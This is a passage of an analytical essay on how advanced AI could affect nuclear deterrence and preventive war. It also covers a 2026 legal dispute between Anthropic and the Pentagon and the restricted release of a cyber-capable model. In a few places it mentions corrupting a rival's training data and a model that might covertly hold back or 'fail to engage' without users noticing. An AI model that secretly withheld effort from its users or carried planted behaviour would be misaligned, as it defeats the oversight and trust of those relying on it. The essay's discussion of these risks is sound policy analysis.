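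Submarines increase the risk to the attacker. Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be as bad as missing every launcher in the example.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike is worthwhile. If π is the chance of disarming the rival, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the attack, the prize for success must be worth at least (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If I is ignored, a 13 per cent chance of success requires a prize nearly seven times as large as the damage. At 95 per cent, a prize worth one nineteenth of the damage is enough. A leader who believed the higher figure would be tempted to strike, though even one nineteenth of the damage from a nuclear war is enormous.

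### The case that deterrence would survive

Fearon mainly argues that a leader could never have good reason to believe the higher figure. He uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence, and accepts that it might make a first strike more likely to succeed than it is today. But the attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse them against the real target. A disarming strike happens only once, so the attacker couldn't watch it work every day and correct its faults, as the operators of an air traffic system can. Simulations would help only as far as the attacker already understood the defences, which governments work hard to hide.

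He also objects to treating superintelligence as able to do anything that physics permits, because this assumes that every defence fails and leaves nothing to discuss. Fearon concedes that deterrence might collapse if an AI could brainwash a foreign president, but says that country might then have several worse problems than nuclear weapons. He relies partly on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who argues that combining the necessary sensor data may be beyond any computer. Winter-Levy is not sure he would make so strong a claim.

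Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, also expect deterrence to survive. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an adviser said that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust that the AI had identified every decoy, and then launch hundreds of warheads based on its findings.

They worry more than Fearon does about speed. A defender with ten years to adapt can probably keep its deterrent, but one with six months may not be able to, and a rival might improve its analysis of existing satellite data without outsiders noticing. They also stress that even successful countermeasures are dangerous. For example, missile trucks that drive faster crash more often, and submarines that communicate less are harder to control in a crisis.

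### The case that it could fail

Besides submarine sensors and missile defences, Hendrycks and colleagues list AI that could pinpoint every mobile launcher, and inventions that nobody can yet foresee. This is more of a warning than a worked-out argument, but it is hard to dismiss. Fearon can show that known methods would struggle, but not that a mind much better than ours would find no others. Neither side can run a realistic test, whether of the defender's arsenal against superintelligence or of the attacker's strike.

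Pimpale makes a more concrete case that does not require superintelligence. He argues that cost, not physics, has protected nuclear arsenals. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, a country can always afford to add missiles faster than its enemy can add interceptors. AI could reverse this by automating engineering and administration. If interceptors cost only $100,000, building more missiles would become a losing strategy. He estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI might need two to five years to build everything it needed.

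Pimpale's article forecasts that AI will cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, but his interceptor example requires a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and cheap decoys would then give the advantage back to the side firing the missiles. He cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research, development and administration make up between about half and 70 per cent of spending. Eliminating all of that spending would reduce costs only two- or threefold. The rest of the saving would have to come from parts and production, where some of the labour is physical. Pimpale replies that much of the price of parts is itself the cost of design and testing, and that military equipment has more paperwork to eliminate. Both points are fair, but it is not obvious that they would bring the saving to a hundredfold.

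His point about timing is stronger. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. If AI exposed a flaw in the design, a replacement might take another decade. Netting and decoys are much quicker to produce than a new submarine fleet. But 100,000 interceptors in orbit would be impossible to hide, and rivals would start to respond well before the last one was in place.

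An attacker might also settle for destroying most of an arsenal rather than all of it. Some strategists hold, in line with long-standing American policy, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so even an incomplete strike could be useful as a threat. Greater accuracy might make that threat more believable. Pimpale expects precise, low-yield warheads to reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands, and *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that conventional missiles might destroy mobile nuclear forces without nuclear first use. Most academic specialists reply that even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States.

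Fearon's argument is the stronger one when a nuclear state has a large, dispersed arsenal and several years' warning, but it is much less secure when the arsenal is small or the state does not notice the danger in time. North Korea, his favourite example, is the nuclear state whose missiles American missile defences would have the best chance of stopping.

### States without nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence does not protect a country that has no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to use them on its behalf. In a war against such a country, economic size and army quality still matter as they did before 1945. Fearon expects AI to improve targeting and help attackers break into military networks. He compares early users of AI to Azerbaijan, whose drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Pruet and colleagues warn that countries left far behind in AI-driven science could face "military irrelevancy"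 unless international agreements protected them.

Fearon guesses that the technology will favour defenders once several states have it, because attackers must expose themselves to cross open ground. The danger would be greatest while only the attacker had it. A non-nuclear state that expected such a period would have good reason to seek a nuclear guarantee or a bomb of its own. A guarantee is less certain than an arsenal, because an ally may care less about the territory than the attacker does, and in Fearon's auction the side that cares less tends to drop out.

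### When the belief is false

Like Mitre, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller, who wrote another chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection, distinguishes what AI can do from what leaders believe it can do. China might attack if it wrongly concluded that an American system would soon find all its submarines. An American president who wrongly trusted the system might order a first strike and bring on the retaliation that it was supposed to prevent.

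Leaders could act dangerously even if they were unsure whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the impression that an enemy can locate nuclear forces might be enough to undermine deterrence. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, but think a government that feared for its country's survival might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from getting one. Pimpale expects governments to react before anyone has built the new weapons, by enlarging their arsenals, allowing less time for decisions and relying more on launching as soon as their sensors report an attack. These changes would make a false alarm more likely to start a war.

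Mueller advises the country that leads in AI not to exaggerate what the technology will do for its armed forces. He doubts that the American government could control the message, because AI companies attract investment by promising that their systems will change everything.

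## Why a rival might attack before the lead takes hold

A government that expects a rival to pull far ahead can fight while it is still strong, or wait and live with whatever terms the rival later sets. The bargaining theory of war explains why fighting may look like the better option even if everyone involved knows that war is wasteful. Fearon set out the theory in 1995, thirty years before he wrote about AGI for RAND.

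### War as a failed bargain

Suppose two equally strong countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each, and each would lose 20 by fighting a war, whoever wins. Each can expect 30 from war, which is half the territory's value minus that loss. Any agreement that gives each side more than 30, such as an even or sixty-forty split, is better for both than war, so it is puzzling that states ever fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, compares this situation to a contract dispute in which both parties would save money by choosing binding arbitration over a trial.

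One reason is that governments keep secrets and have an interest in bluffing. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives the example of Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But it could not prove this to the Russians without revealing how it planned to beat them, so Russia refused to compromise and Japan attacked.

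AI could make such misjudgements more common. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already compromised its forces.

The commitment problem can also cause war, even when neither side has secrets and each fully understands the other's motives. A country that is growing stronger would like to keep the peace by promising not to exploit its future strength, but no court or world government can hold it to that promise.

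Fearon stresses that the declining country can have a motive to attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. In the Gulf War of 1991, which he cites as an example, Iraq was never going to invade the United States. But if it had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, its control of oil would have given it great leverage over American policy. The historian A.J.P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". That is a sweeping claim, though Fearon agrees that preventive motives have mattered more than the fear of an imminent attack.

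### How large a fall in power leads to war

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows when the commitment problem is bad enough to cause a war. Two states divide something worth 1 a year to whoever controls all of it. If they fight, the winner keeps all of it from then on. The declining state would win a war this year with probability p, and the war would leave it worse off by c in every year that followed. It values a benefit next year at a fraction δ of the same benefit today, so an income of 1 a year for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10 if δ is 0.9.

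Fighting now is therefore worth (p − c)/(1 − δ) to the declining state.

If it waits, its chance of winning falls by Δ next year and stays there. The rising state can try to buy it off, but the most it can hand over this year is everything, which is worth 1. From next year it will offer only enough to make fighting pointless, which is p − Δ − c a year. Waiting is then worth at most 1 + δ(p − Δ − c)/(1 − δ). The declining state attacks if fighting now is worth more than that, and the comparison simplifies to:

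Δ > ((1 − δ)/δ)(1 − p + c)

The formula applies only if fighting next year would still be worthwhile, meaning that p − Δ is at least c. Otherwise, the rising state can offer nothing from next year on and the declining state will accept that, so waiting is worth exactly 1.

The table takes two equally matched states (p = 0.5) with δ at 0.9.

| Yearly cost of war (c) | Fall in the chance of winning (Δ) | Value of fighting now | Most that waiting can be worth | Better choice |
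|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 3.25 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 2.8 | Attack |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 1.0 | Attack |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Wait |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Wait |

When war costs 0.2 a year, the threshold is 0.7 divided by 9, so a small fall of about 0.08 is enough, from an even chance of winning to 42 per cent. A real government could hardly hand over everything for a year. If it could offer at most half, a fall of just over 0.02 would be enough.

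Once the cost of war, c, reaches 0.4, no expected fall in power is large enough to justify an attack. At a cost of 0.45, which is closer to nuclear war, even a state that expected to lose all its power next year would rather have one good year, worth 1, than a war worth 0.5. A full nuclear exchange would probably cost far more than anything the two sides were arguing about, which would make the value of fighting negative.

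The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If the fall of 0.1 in the table's second row took two years, at 0.05 a year, the two states could avoid war. The rising state could offer the declining state 75 per cent of the benefits in the first year, 70 per cent in the second and 20 per cent after that, and the declining state would do no better by fighting. If the whole fall comes at once, the rising state cannot offer enough in a single year to compensate the declining state. Powell finds that bargaining also fails in several other kinds of conflict, including civil wars and coups, when power shifts quickly and by a large amount.

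The threshold depends on who makes the offers. Fearon lets the rising state dictate terms, so it keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers and keeps the savings, which makes peace more attractive to it. If both states are very patient, war is certain only when Δ exceeds d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the benefits that fighting would destroy. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the benefits, Δ must exceed 0.25, and if it would destroy half, no fall is large enough. Both versions suggest that very destructive wars are hard to justify as a way to prevent decline, but their thresholds for less destructive wars differ widely.

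Powell also considers bargains over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights. A country that gives up some of its advanced chips today will be weaker in the next negotiation, and its rival can then demand more. Fearon had shown that states can still avoid war if each concession shifts the balance only slightly. A concession that causes a sudden jump in power is much more dangerous, and handing over a powerful AI model might be such a concession.

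Large advantages from striking first create a similar problem. Suppose each side would win 70 per cent of the time if it attacked first and only 30 per cent if it waited for the other to attack. If the two sides' costs of war add up to less than 0.4, on the same scale where everything in dispute is worth 1, at least one side will gain by attacking however they divide it. AI that made a surprise cyberattack very effective could widen the gap between those percentages. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have caused wars by themselves, since even in July 1914 leaders did not reason in this way. He thinks they mainly leave less room for compromise when something else has gone wrong.

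### Fear of destruction

So far the worst result of decline has been losing everything in dispute. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage may fear something worse, such as occupation or the end of its own rule. Suppose it would then lose a further 1 a year forever, starting next year. At a δ of 0.9, this further loss has a present value of 9.

In the more damaging war, fighting was worth 0.5 and waiting was worth 1. A 6 per cent chance of destruction is enough to make fighting the better choice, because it lowers the value of waiting by more than 0.5. So a leader who would never fight a nuclear power over lost influence might do so over a small risk to the country's survival.

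But this assumes that a state that fought now and lost would escape destruction. If defeat also meant destruction, fighting now would be worth minus 4, and war would make sense only if the chance of destruction after waiting exceeded about 56 per cent. A war between nuclear powers is probably closer to this case, since it could cause the destruction the attacker was trying to prevent. Fear of destruction is therefore a much better reason for a limited attack that the government expects to survive than for a general war.

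### RAND's estimate of the danger

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, examined how these pressures might apply to AGI. RAND later published a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The framework has four variables, which correspond roughly to the terms of the model.

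The first factor is the expected shift in the balance of power. *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders (Clark, 2025), quotes RAND's finding that the danger is greatest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to gamble.

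The second variable is how well an attack would work. Burning down a data centre does little good if the target can move the work elsewhere and lose only a month. RAND advises spreading AI development over many well-protected sites rather than relying on a few vulnerable ones. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry. This protection is expensive, though, and Mueller notes elsewhere that it may slow a country's own progress.

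The third variable is what an attacker could lose, through retaliation and escalation as well as in the attack itself. The RAND researchers think leaders might gamble on war if they believed that force could save them from enemies bent on their destruction without starting a general war that would destroy them anyway. It would be hard for leaders to believe both things about a nuclear-armed rival.

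The fourth variable is whether leaders think conflict is inevitable, where conflict means either war or intolerable demands from the rival once it is stronger. A government that expects tolerable treatment can accept even a steep decline. Canada, for example, has long lived beside a much more powerful country without considering a preventive attack on it.

Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The framework helps explain why, since an attack is likely only if a leader holds several beliefs at once. If a leader had a 40 per cent chance of holding each of four necessary beliefs, and they were independent, the chance of holding all four would be under 3 per cent. In practice the beliefs are linked, because a president who becomes convinced that superintelligence is close may also come to believe that the lead will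 last and that the rival will abuse it. Clark concludes from this that explaining the power of AI to politicians could itself make war more likely.

The study also found that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one. In the model, this could be because a state that already has AGI may be confident of winning and may expect to suffer less. With p at 0.9 and c at 0.1, the threshold drops to about 0.02, and the loss of a monopoly could easily exceed that. The leading country may therefore be more dangerous than its rival when the rival is about to catch up.

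### Would a great power submit?

Other writers think RAND is too optimistic. An article in the online publication AI Frontiers defends the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. The threatened superpower would instead threaten sabotage, and the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is based on that threat. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mostly because of the commitment problem.

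*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the risk of attack to argue against racing to build superintelligence. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. That advantage would also give China good reason to stop the United States from getting there, so the race could start a war. Anyone who doubts that China would react so strongly has reason to question whether the advantage is worth racing for. The argument works well against people who expect a decisive advantage, but a government might still race for economic reasons.

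Britain in 1939, a case Powell discusses, supports the idea that states will fight rather than submit. For several years the British government made concessions to Hitler, partly because it did not know how much he wanted. It became more willing to fight as it learned more. A few days before the war, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, he could see no way of accommodating him. By then Britain had learned enough to see that no acceptable bargain existed. Unlike a government considering an attack today, however, Britain did not have to consider that its capital might be destroyed within an hour.

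Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and the RAND researchers at the low end. Some of this disagreement arises because the two groups are considering different events. A state may well act against a rival without going to war, for example by corrupting the rival's training data or bribing an engineer, so it is consistent to expect a lot of sabotage and very little bombing.

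China might not want to interfere. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may be content to let the United States reach AGI first if they expect to copy it and put it to better use. They may also doubt that the US government could control a system that a private company built. In either case, spying would serve them better than an attack.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

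The best evidence about preventive attacks comes from efforts to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The United States has considered attacking both of its main nuclear rivals. The idea of a preventive war against the Soviet Union outlasted Truman's presidency, and Dwight Eisenhower raised it in a 1953 letter to his Secretary of State. He seems to have believed that the United States could deter a Soviet attack, but he worried that the expense of doing so for ever might drive the country to dictatorship or to war. In that case, he suggested, it might have a duty to fight "at the most propitious moment". Powell treats this as a separate cause of war, since a state may prefer a terrible war to the endless expense of deterrence. Eisenhower did not attack, and the Soviet arsenal soon made attacking far more dangerous.

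A decade later, according to Fuhrmann's survey of such cases, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, John F. Kennedy seriously considered using force to stop the Chinese programme. His officials discussed sending Taiwanese saboteurs and even using tactical nuclear weapons. They held back, partly because of the likely military consequences, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The Soviet Union also considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites during the 1969 border crisis, when China already had the bomb.

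Israel has been readier to act. In 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor that France had supplied and international inspectors were monitoring. Iranian aircraft had bombed it the year before but did only minor damage. The Israeli raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin justified it as the prevention of "another Holocaust", so he plainly feared destruction rather than lost influence. In 2007 Israel bombed a Syrian reactor before it began operating. George W. Bush had declined to bomb it. He thought the mission would be easy but worried about the reaction to an unannounced attack on a sovereign country, though few leaders condemned Israel after its strike.

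Both targets suited a preventive attack. Each was the most important site in its country's programme, neither country was about to build a bomb, and Israel could expect to avoid a major war. India faced a harder choice over Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Indira Gandhi approved a raid in the 1980s, then cancelled it at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks the raid could well have led to war, and Indian officials also feared international condemnation.

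Attacks on Iran have been more varied. Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant by changing their speed. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never admitted it. Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed several nuclear scientists, and American bombers then struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026.

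Fuhrmann had warned years earlier that Iran's many facilities made a successful attack less likely than in Iraq or Syria, but the attackers went ahead anyway. By 2025 Israel had badly weakened Iran's air defences and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah, which reduced the threat of retaliation. This fits the bargaining theory, in which lower expected losses from war make a smaller shift in power worth fighting over. It is weak evidence, however, because nobody measured the losses and probabilities beforehand, and it is easy to choose values afterwards that make any decision look rational.

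*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked or seriously considered attacking the nuclear infrastructure of a country without nuclear weapons. The likelihood of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. Their decisions depended on how threatening they found the programme, and they accepted serious consequences when they thought the danger was grave. An attack was also more likely if the two countries had fought before or if the target state had a highly authoritarian government. Other researchers later reran the journal version of the analysis (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) with the original data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of past conflict, which confirms the calculation but adds no new cases.

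These findings seem to favour those who expect states to risk war, but the data cover targets that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and they count plans as well as attacks. The only attack on a nuclear-armed country's programme in Fuhrmann's survey came in 1991, when Iraq, already at war, fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed by a wide margin. Leaders have considered such attacks several times, but in peacetime they have always decided against them. This peacetime restraint seems the more relevant precedent for the United States and China.

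The attacks may not have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann cite several sceptics about Osirak, including Dan Reiter and Richard Betts. Iraq enriched uranium in secret after the raid, and when American aircraft bombed its nuclear sites in 1991, they missed some that the United States did not know about. An attack can thus make a rival more determined and leave the attacker knowing less about what the rival is doing.

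### How AI differs from a reactor

Israel had to destroy only one building in Iraq and one in Syria, but AI development depends on data centres, power stations, chip factories and many researchers. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit them all, since the largest training runs may depend on a handful of sites. But an owner who keeps a copy of the model elsewhere and has enough spare chips can run it again after the attack.

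A rival would also find it hard to know when to attack. Israel could aim to strike the Syrian reactor before it began operating, but AI has no such obvious threshold. According to the same RAND essay, intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely ever to be reliable enough to justify a war. Delaney thinks that China would probably have time to notice and respond if the move to superintelligence took months or years, but that an unexpected breakthrough could catch it unawares. A government might wait until it was too late, or attack a programme that would never have succeeded.

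Chinese developers learn a great deal from American AI, whereas a bomb programme offers its rivals very little. Wrecking the leading laboratory would deprive these developers of ideas and of models to copy, which weakens the case for an attack as long as they can keep up. This deterrent would be much weaker if the leader stopped releasing its best models, because Chinese developers would then have less to lose.

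Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions restricts attacks on nuclear power stations but has no special rule for data centres. General protections for civilian property would still apply, and a data centre that trains a military model may also serve hospitals and banks. But Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 even though it was officially a civilian facility.

The biggest practical difference may be that attacks on AI can be cheap and hard to trace. Mueller lists methods ranging from missiles and assassination to subtle sabotage and software manipulation. He observes that defences deter attackers only if they have something to lose by attacking. A government with almost nothing to lose has little reason not to try, even if the chance of success is tiny. Stuxnet took years of work and probably a great deal of money, but it did not lead to war. A government unwilling to bomb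 a data centre might still try to corrupt a model inside it.

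## How the company's own government might react

The sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of force. A company whose AI could shut down a foreign power grid would hold some of that force. The company's home government would want the capability for its spies and soldiers. It would also worry that a chief executive could sell it to the wrong customer, withhold it in a war, or start a conflict the country had not chosen.

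Ukraine has already had to depend on one company's decisions in a war. After the Russian invasion of February 2022, its troops and drones relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. That September, explosive sea drones that Ukraine had sent towards the Russian fleet in Crimea lost their connection. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) first said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off the coverage. Isaacson then corrected this, saying that Starlink had never been active there and that Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to turn it on. Musk feared that the attack could lead to nuclear war, and said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". He may have been right about the risk, but nobody had elected him to judge it, and neither Kyiv nor Washington could overrule him that night. The Pentagon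 gained more say in 2023, when it signed a contract with SpaceX for Ukraine's service.

### From customer to owner

The government's mildest option is to buy access to the model on terms the company sets. Mitre urged officials to go at least this far, by giving military operators the technology and enough computing power to experiment with it. Rivals learn more from the terms than from the purchase itself, since banks and retailers buy similar models. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations, so Chinese planners already had reason to count its models as part of American power.

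Testing before release gives the government advance warning of new models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes an order Trump signed that June, which asks developers to submit their strongest models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The review is voluntary, and the National Security Agency (NSA) helps design its classified tests. A rival might be glad that someone was checking for accidents, but it would also notice that an agency that breaks into foreign networks could see each new model first.

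Under licensing, a company needs permission to release a model, and officials can refuse permission or choose the customers. Foreign governments would find a refusal hard to interpret, because Washington might think the model too dangerous for anyone or might want to keep it for itself.

A government can also place officials inside the company, much as American bank regulators keep examiners at the largest banks year-round. These officials could see unreleased models, so the government would not have to wait for the announcement in Mitre's scenario. A foreign intelligence service might see their presence as the first stage of a takeover. But the officials would also let Washington vouch for what the company was doing, which it can hardly do if it learns about new models from the press.

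The government could also try to force the company to cooperate. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President make companies fill government orders before those of other customers. It is unclear whether he could use it to make a developer supply a model without its usual restrictions. If he could, rivals would have even less reason to rely on a company's promise to keep its AI out of war.

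Nationalisation would give the state the model, the chips and the power to decide what the company builds next. A president would probably need Congress to authorise it. Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Congress had put the production of nuclear material under government ownership in 1946, but the government had created that industry itself. Anthropic's shareholders would be entitled to compensation, and the company was worth almost $2 trillion when it went public in November 2026. The company's best researchers could also resign.

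Rivals would see a nationalised laboratory as a weapons programme. They would expect its advances to reach the armed forces sooner, which in Fearon's model strengthens the case for attacking early. But they would know to seek promises from the government, which would have the power to keep them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine could select a target and fire on it without human approval.

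That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance of citizens. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had not foreseen how much AI could learn about citizens.

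On 24 February 2026 he met Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense). Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve. The second threat implied that Anthropic was too valuable to lose, which conflicted with treating it as too dangerous to use.

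Amodei refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. A rival government could conclude that one company's limits do little to restrain the American armed forces when a competitor is ready to take its place.

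On 3 March, Anthropic became the first American company to be formally designated a supply chain risk, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect*. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum had made the case for the designation, emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. One law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that this law did not cover Anthropic. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose penalties this broad.

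The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers "any person" who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. For the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas held that a company that trains a model to refuse tasks is manipulating it, however good its reasons. He also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of Anthropic's opinions, a finding that is hard to reconcile with Lin's.

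### Is a developer's influence a security risk?

The Pentagon's first argument, made in Michael's memorandum, was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, much as Musk could withhold Starlink's signal during a battle. The evidence in California contradicted this. Once the Pentagon has installed a model on its own systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it.

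The government dropped that claim and relied instead on the influence a developer has over a model before delivery. Anthropic decides during training what Claude will refuse to do, and it makes the models that will replace the current one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the appeals court considered this sufficient. Katsas wrote that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

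The examples were weaker than the argument. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. In the other example, an Anthropic executive had asked a military contractor about Claude's role in an operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) identifies the operation, based on press reports that Anthropic gave the court, as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that his company did not object to that use of Claude.

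Still, the general worry is reasonable, because no one can read a model's intentions from its files, and tests may miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. The problem would be worse with a superintelligence that planned whole campaigns, because its users might not notice when it was holding something back.

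But this is a reason to distrust every developer. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models, leaving distrust of Anthropic as its only objection. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Washington, thought Congress was concerned with hostile or deceptive interference, and that the majority's reading would let the Pentagon threaten any contractor whose terms it disliked. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, which could also count as a supply-chain risk.

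The surviving designation still bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using Anthropic's products in defence work, but the ruling does not bar other agencies from using them. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

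The two sides now describe the dispute differently. In a television interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael complained that Anthropic's terms also forbid battlefield management and weapons development. The California court recorded only the two limits.

### The release of Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, less than six weeks after Trump had told agencies to stop using its products. Because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the company gave it to only about 50 organisations, mostly operators of critical infrastructure. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) supported the restriction, which gave the software industry time to prepare. Some experts suspected a marketing ploy. David Sacks,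 a frequent critic of Anthropic who had been the White House's AI adviser, thought the danger was mostly real, according to Newsmax's *White House, Anthropic Discuss Risks of AI* (2026).

Anthropic, a private company, had briefed senior officials beforehand but chose for itself which organisations would be able to repair their systems first. The US government responded by asking for access. The White House chief of staff met Amodei on 17 April, and according to news reports around that time, the NSA was already using the model.

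Later that month Anthropic proposed admitting about 70 more organisations, and the White House objected, mainly over security. Some officials also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the new organisations without slowing down the government's own use, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. The government was now trying to protect both the public and its own access, and an outsider could not easily tell which mattered more.

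The arrangement broke down in June. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust* gives the officials' account. They had approved a list of 111 organisations, then learned that about 50 others already had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic revoked its access, but Amazon then reported a security weakness in Anthropic's newest model. The administration imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards that had become widely available three days earlier. A person close to Anthropic disputes parts of this account and denies that the company withheld the name of a partner.

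On 26 June the government allowed some American companies to use Mythos again, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The government lifted the controls completely at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. It had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

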